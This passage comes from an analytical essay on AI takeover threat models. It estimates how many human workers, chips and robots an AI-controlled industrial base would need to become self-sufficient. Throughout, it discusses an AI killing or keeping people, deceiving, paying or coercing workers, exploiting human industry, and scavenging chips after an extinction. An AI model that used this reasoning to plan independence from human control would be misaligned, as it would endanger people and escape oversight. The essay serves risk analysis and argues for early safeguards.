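| Failure rate | Still working after 5 years | Still working after 10 years | Time until a tenth remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 a year (as in *GATE*) | 22% | 5% | About 8 years |
| 0.17 a year (average life of six years) | 43% | 19% | About 14 years |

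A base that started with a million chips and needed 100,000 could therefore last 8 to 14 years if it ran all of them. If it ran only 100,000 and kept the other 900,000 switched off as spares, it would lose 17,000 to 30,000 a year, and the spares would last about 30 to 54 years, assuming that chips do not deteriorate in storage. The AI systems could make the supply last longer by making their software more efficient, which Cotra suggests they might do before expanding their hardware.

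For the first few years, the base would need people mainly for power, cooling and repairs. Under the earlier assumption, this means about 450,000 electricity workers at today's level of automation, compared with nearly two million workers if the chip industry also had to keep running. The 450,000 figure may be an overestimate, since some of today's electricity workers build new capacity, which the base could postpone.

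### One working generation or indefinitely

Over a working lifetime of about 40 years, many bases would run out of chips, and probably of parts for chipmaking machines. Repair could delay this. ASML reuses 90 per cent of the parts returned by customers and its own factories, though a base without ASML's suppliers might reuse a smaller share.

A base that only has to last one generation does not need children. With the same shares as in a growing city of trained adults (p = 0.9 and c = 0.2), a base with 20,000 industrial workers would need about 29,000 residents, compared with 100,000 in the first calculation.

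But those workers would retire. If their ages were spread evenly over a 40-year career at the start, three quarters of them would have retired after 30 years. To have 20,000 workers left at that point, the base would have to start with 80,000. It could start with fewer if it chose young workers or automated jobs as people left them. The IEA expects two out of every three new hires at energy companies between now and 2035 to replace someone who retires.

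To last indefinitely, the base must be able to replace everything, including its lithography machines, the tools that make them and the mines that supply the materials. If it still depends on people, it must replace them too, so they would have to raise children, which brings p back to about a half. The population would also have to be large enough to avoid harmful inbreeding. By Hein and colleagues' estimate, a base with industrial work for only 100 people would therefore still need a population of at least 1,000, unless it could automate those last 100 jobs.

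## Whether an AI-run industry would need many people, a few or none

Writers on AI disagree widely about how many people an AI-controlled industry would need. Some expect it to need millions for decades. Others think it could run without people within ten years, or that it could rely on human industry until it had something better.

### Why killing everyone might be suicide

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, warned that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. People run the power stations, make replacement parts, and staff the global chip supply chain. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity and eventually its chips.

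AI Impacts considers several ways an AI could get the skilled work it needs done. The AI might work out how to do everything itself, but it could be confident of this only after trying, so killing everyone first would stake its future on untested skills. Good robot hands would reduce this risk but not remove it, since most people have good hands and still find skilled trades hard to learn. People would probably notice if the AI practised beforehand, because an AI running a chip factory is much easier to detect than an AI lying about its goals. The AI could also enslave or persuade the workers, but there are a great many of them in many countries.

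The argument depends on the AI having long-term goals and so needing to survive. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might lack such goals, but thinks it would then also have less reason to seize power.

This is a strong argument against a sudden massacre in today's world, but a much weaker one against an AI that waits, or that kills most people and keeps the workers it needs. One reader of the post objected that it includes no attempt to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so misses obvious partial solutions.

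### Cotra's forecast of ten years

Cotra agrees that an AI would have to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, but in January 2026 she wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

She writes that such a population would at first need robots to maintain the existing power supply, buildings and chips. Once it could no longer add copies by making its software more efficient, the robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

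If people still built and maintained the power stations by hand, even a capable AI might depend on them until enough robots were in place. Cotra doubts that the shortage of robots would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would make so much money by ending it.

In another post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes three milestones in automation. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce at least some output without people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. Farming is heavily mechanized but has not reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters would sit idle if nobody could work in the fields.

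Adequacy is close to a critical population of zero, but slightly easier, because an industry could limp along without people while it gradually shrank.

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting systems would need far less data to learn mining, electrical work or chipmaking, so her forecast for factories depends heavily on her forecast for AI research. If software progress slowed, robots would have to learn each trade roughly as they do now.

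### Lee's forecast of fifty years

In their conversation, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

His main reason is experience with simpler robots. Six years before the conversation, he went to see delivery robots made by a company called Starship, wheeled boxes that carried lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, which he thinks is probably because of maintenance, reliability and thin profits. Humanoid robots are far more complicated, and even after someone builds a good prototype, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion cheap,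 repairable ones.

He also doubts that companies will want to automate the last part of most jobs. A simple machine bolted to the floor can often do 90 per cent of a task for less money than a humanoid robot, if someone puts the box of parts next to it. This is a good reason to expect people in factories for a long time, but a weaker reason to think an AI would need them, because an AI trying to become independent of people might pay to automate the expensive last 10 per cent when a company would not.

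Cotra also asked about a weaker milestone, in which millions of robots do nearly all the work and a few thousand unskilled people do the rest under AI instruction. Lee thinks an AI-run society with willing human workers could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace those workers. But he expects it to need far more than thousands of people, because they would have to be spread all over the world.

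### Using human industry first

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think an AI could become dangerous without first building its own industry. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that it could use people's computers, factories and laboratories for as long as it needed them. Existing robots could build better robot factories, and existing DNA laboratories could make the AI's own biological tools, until it no longer needed people.

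They also point out that an AI doesn't need decades to raise workers for mental tasks, since a trained model is easy to copy. They estimate that around 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025, shortly after its release.

They show that an AI could start from a working industrial base, but not how long it would need human help, since that depends on how quickly it could invent something better. Cotra says it is hard to rule out that a superintelligent AI could become self-sufficient through microscopic machines before robots make that possible. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find a way, but that it might take decades.

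AI Impacts could accept most of this. An AI that uses human industry still needs the people who run it, and would be foolish to kill them early. The disagreement is about how long the AI would need them, which depends on robots, chips, unwritten knowledge and how long existing equipment lasts.

### What robots can do now

Manufacturers are making many more humanoid robots, but few of the robots do industrial work. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 in 2025, with output doubling every six months. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. Over 60 per cent were for entertainment, data collection or research, while manufacturing took 13 per cent and logistics 5 per cent, together about 4,000 robots. Shipments for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September,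 according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), but factories and warehouses were still testing whether humanoid robots would work there.

Conventional industrial robots are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025. These robots fit Lee's description, in which a specialised machine does most of a job and a person does the rest.

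Robots' hands may no longer be their main problem. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best ones match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand, but that it is much harder to build a robot that can repeat a task hundreds of times a day for years, especially in a dusty factory or outdoors. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) adds that the most impressive demonstrations involve tasks that take people a few minutes at most, whereas rebuilding an engine takes hours and requires keeping track of what is already done. The evidence on hands has moved towards Cotra, who suspected that robots' brains were holding them back more than their bodies, but the evidence on reliability still favours Lee.

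Robots can also be slower than people. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen Kuavo robots that load parts at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. The robots completed over 60,000 parts in a year. At 15 seconds per part, one person could load 60,000 in 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work.

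Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, says its Walker S2 is 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human worker. A person still has to change the robot's hands or tools between some tasks.

Slow robots could still replace a lot of labour if they worked day and night. A robot working at 40 per cent of human speed for 8,760 hours a year would do as much as 1.75 people working 2,000 hours each. About 1.1 million robots could then replace the 1.95 million industrial workers in the earlier estimate for an AI-controlled base, if robots could do all their jobs.

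Factories might be able to make that many fairly soon. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, producers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The supply of precision gears now limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year. A design with very dexterous hands might need at least three times as many gears.

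The robot factories would need people too. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 staff, not counting those who make the components. They assume ordinary human workers and managers, so the number might be lower if robots could help build robots.

### How reliability determines the number of helpers

In March 2026 a Xiaomi robot fitted nuts on a car production line with a success rate of 90.2 per cent. Four months later the company claimed 98 per cent, compared with about 99 per cent for people, according to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026). On these figures the robot's failure rate fell to about a fifth of what it had been, but Xiaomi had not published how often people had to step in.

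A simple calculation shows why that matters so much. Suppose a million robots work around the clock, each performing one operation every 76 seconds (the pace required in Xiaomi's March test), and a person needs two minutes to fix each failure. The last column uses the earlier ratio of five residents per worker.

| Success rate | Failures per robot per year | Full-time helpers | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
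| 98% | About 8,300 | 138,000 | 690,000 |
| 99% | About 4,150 | 69,000 | 350,000 |
| 99.9% | 415 | 6,900 | 35,000 |
| 99.99% | 41 | 690 | 3,500 |
| 99.999% | 4 | 70 | 350 |

Cotra's few thousand people would therefore be enough for a million robots at a success rate somewhat above 99.9 per cent, if the robots were close enough together to share helpers. Lee notes that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, and that the time needed to reach 99.99 per cent proved very hard to predict. In the table, going from 99 to 99.99 per cent cuts the number of helpers a hundredfold.

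The table may be too pessimistic, because robots could learn to recover from their own mistakes. People also fail at Xiaomi's task about once in a hundred attempts, but they can pick up a dropped nut themselves. For an AI-controlled base, how often robots need outside help matters more than how often they fail.

Robots also wear out. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 operating hours over six months and says the forearm was the most common point of hardware failure. A robot running day and night would reach 1,250 hours in 52 days. Figure reported few failures, but Assembly Magazine points out that the company published no data on how well the robots met their performance goals.

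A base with a million robots that last five years must build 200,000 replacements a year. If they last one year, it needs a million a year, twice what the current supply of gears allows. If they last a week, as in one of Lee's examples, it needs 52 million a year or a very large repair industry. In June, Fortune (2026) still described humanoids as expensive, fragile and dependent on highly structured surroundings.

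### How simple a chip industry could be

Even very good robots would need chips. In an online debate about an AI left alone in the world, one participant argued that the AI would not have to copy today's chip industry, which companies have optimised for cost rather than simplicity. The participant suggested that it could use electron-beam lithography instead of extreme ultraviolet machines.

An ultraviolet machine projects a whole pattern onto a wafer at once. An electron beam draws the pattern bit by bit, which is slow but can make very fine features with a much simpler machine. An AI that could not buy ultraviolet machines might fill square kilometres of warehouse with electron-beam machines, though no company would do so when it could buy the faster ones.

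The minimum drawing time for one layer is

time = charge needed per unit of area × area drawn ÷ beam current

If the electron-sensitive coating needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and the pattern covers half of a 300-millimetre wafer (about 350 square centimetres), a beam of 100 nanoamperes would take 350,000 seconds, or about four days, to write one layer. If a chip had 20 fine layers, one machine could complete four or five wafers a year.

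That is far too slow for a commercial factory but might be enough for a small base. A base that runs 100,000 processors and loses 30,000 a year needs 1,000 wafers annually, if each wafer yields 30 working chips. About 220 machines could draw that many. A 1-nanoampere beam would be easier to focus finely, but the base would then need about 22,000 machines. These inputs are only illustrative and leave out downtime and the base's other chips, such as memory. Still, they suggest that slow drawing need not rule out a small chip industry.

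Thousands of identical machines would also suit robots better than a few extremely complicated ones, because robots that learned to repair one could repair all of them.

Electron-beam lithography would spare the base from building one of the hardest machines in chipmaking, but the base would still need most of the others. It would have to purify silicon, deposit and etch thin layers, make the coatings and test the chips. An electron-beam machine also needs a good vacuum, precise mechanics and its own electronics. Nobody in the debate described a complete minimal factory, so the claim that it would be "very much simpler" is plausible but untested.

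It is also unclear how much human work today's chip factories need, and neither Lee nor Cotra had a figure. Lee supposes that the factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly for repairs and unexpected problems. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain, starting with TSMC, and count what people and robots each do.

### Learning what nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in the industry know small things about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain fault.

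Cotra answers that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still there, since chip factories cannot keep up with demand. She adds that a more general AI might manage without the experts by reading the manuals, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error. But Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, points out that companies have less reason to automate many of the obscure suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work.

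The Kuavo robots are a small example of learning on the job. When they arrived, they could not grip the bearing parts steadily, and they needed about 15,000 practice grasps. City News Service reports that success rates above 95 per cent were feasible in a laboratory, but that oil stains, changing light and people walking past made the task harder in the factory. Factory staff had to keep collecting new data to hold the success rate above 98 per cent.

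Practice of this kind works well for common tasks but badly for rare ones. If a machine needs a certain repair once a week and a robot needs 15,000 attempts to learn it, learning on one machine would take almost 300 years. With 1,000 identical machines and robots that share what they learn, it would take 15 weeks. An AI that needed only ten attempts could learn the repair on one machine in ten weeks.

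There are early signs of such learning. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's Astra, a model not designed to control machines, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. But mistakes matter far more in a chip factory than in a painting, because they can ruin months of work or break a machine that nobody can replace.

### How long the old equipment would last

One participant in the same online debate went further than AI Impacts' scenario and imagined that everyone had died, leaving a single human-level AI on a chip with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. The robots would collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and build more robots from scrap. The AI would have decades to learn to make chips, since solar panels can work for 30 years.

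The other participant objected that the robots and chips would fail within weeks or months, because the electricity grid would collapse and no industry would supply spare parts. He dropped this objection for an AI with its own solar power, and accepted that such an AI could rebuild an industry, though slowly and painfully.

Off-grid power seems manageable on a small scale. If a processor and its cooling use one kilowatt day and night, and solar panels produce a fifth of their rated power on average, each processor needs about 5 kilowatts of panels, roughly what fits on the roof of a house. It also needs batteries for the night. A base with 100,000 processors would need 500 megawatts of panels, as much as a large solar farm.

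An AI could also keep itself supplied with chips for a long time by scavenging a large reserve. If it collected 100 million processors, ran them all and needed only 100,000, it would have enough working processors for about 23 years at the higher failure rate in the earlier table and 41 years at the lower one. The claim in the debate that individual chips survive for decades is hard to reconcile with the lifetimes of about three to seven years given earlier, though careful cooling might help.

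Robots are the weakest part of the scenario today. Manufacturers made about 54,000 humanoids between the start of 2025 and September 2026, mostly for shows and laboratories. That is one for every 420 people who work in electricity. These robots could not keep the grid running if everyone died now, so AI Impacts is right about the present. A small group of robots with solar power might keep working for a while, but they would have to learn to repair their own hands, motors and batteries before these wore out. If there were ten million capable robots, the years of stored chips would give them a realistic chance to build the rest.

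### Needing workers without needing their consent

An industry that needs people's work doesn't necessarily need them to agree with its purpose. People who maintain power stations mostly do it for wages, and need not approve of how the electricity is used. An AI could pay workers through ordinary companies, deceive them about who was in charge, or threaten them.

Controlling ten million workers in many countries would take a government or something like one, and many people would have a chance to notice and resist. Cotra worries more about an industry that needs only thousands or hundreds of workers, because a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could then be enough to staff it.

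Workers also have more bargaining power when their skills are scarce. If only a few thousand engineers can keep the chip factories running, they can bargain by refusing to work, but the AI can replace them if anyone could do the job by following instructions through an earpiece. Lee hopes people would not put up with such an arrangement, but each worker would be much weaker alone than in a strike that everyone joined.

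A strike would also work faster in some industries than in others. A base with no power of its own might fail within days if grid workers walked out, but it could run for years on its stock of chips if chipmakers did. Grid workers would therefore have far more leverage, although a blackout would also cut power to their own homes, water supply and hospitals.

Even if an AI needed a large human workforce, that need would protect only some people. A base's ten million residents would be about one in 800 of the world's population. An AI that depended on them would have a practical reason to keep them and their families alive, but not necessarily anyone else.

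While an AI depends on people, they have time to respond. To end that dependence, the AI would have to build robots, train them in many trades and secure its own power and materials, and people could watch for these steps. Cotra argues that developers should not wait for clear signs of self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place, partly because it will be hard to tell how replaceable the last human workers are.

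The protection also depends on the AI understanding what it needs. A less capable system might attack power grids or release a disease without working out who would maintain its computers afterwards. It would stop working when the electricity failed, but by then many people could be dead.
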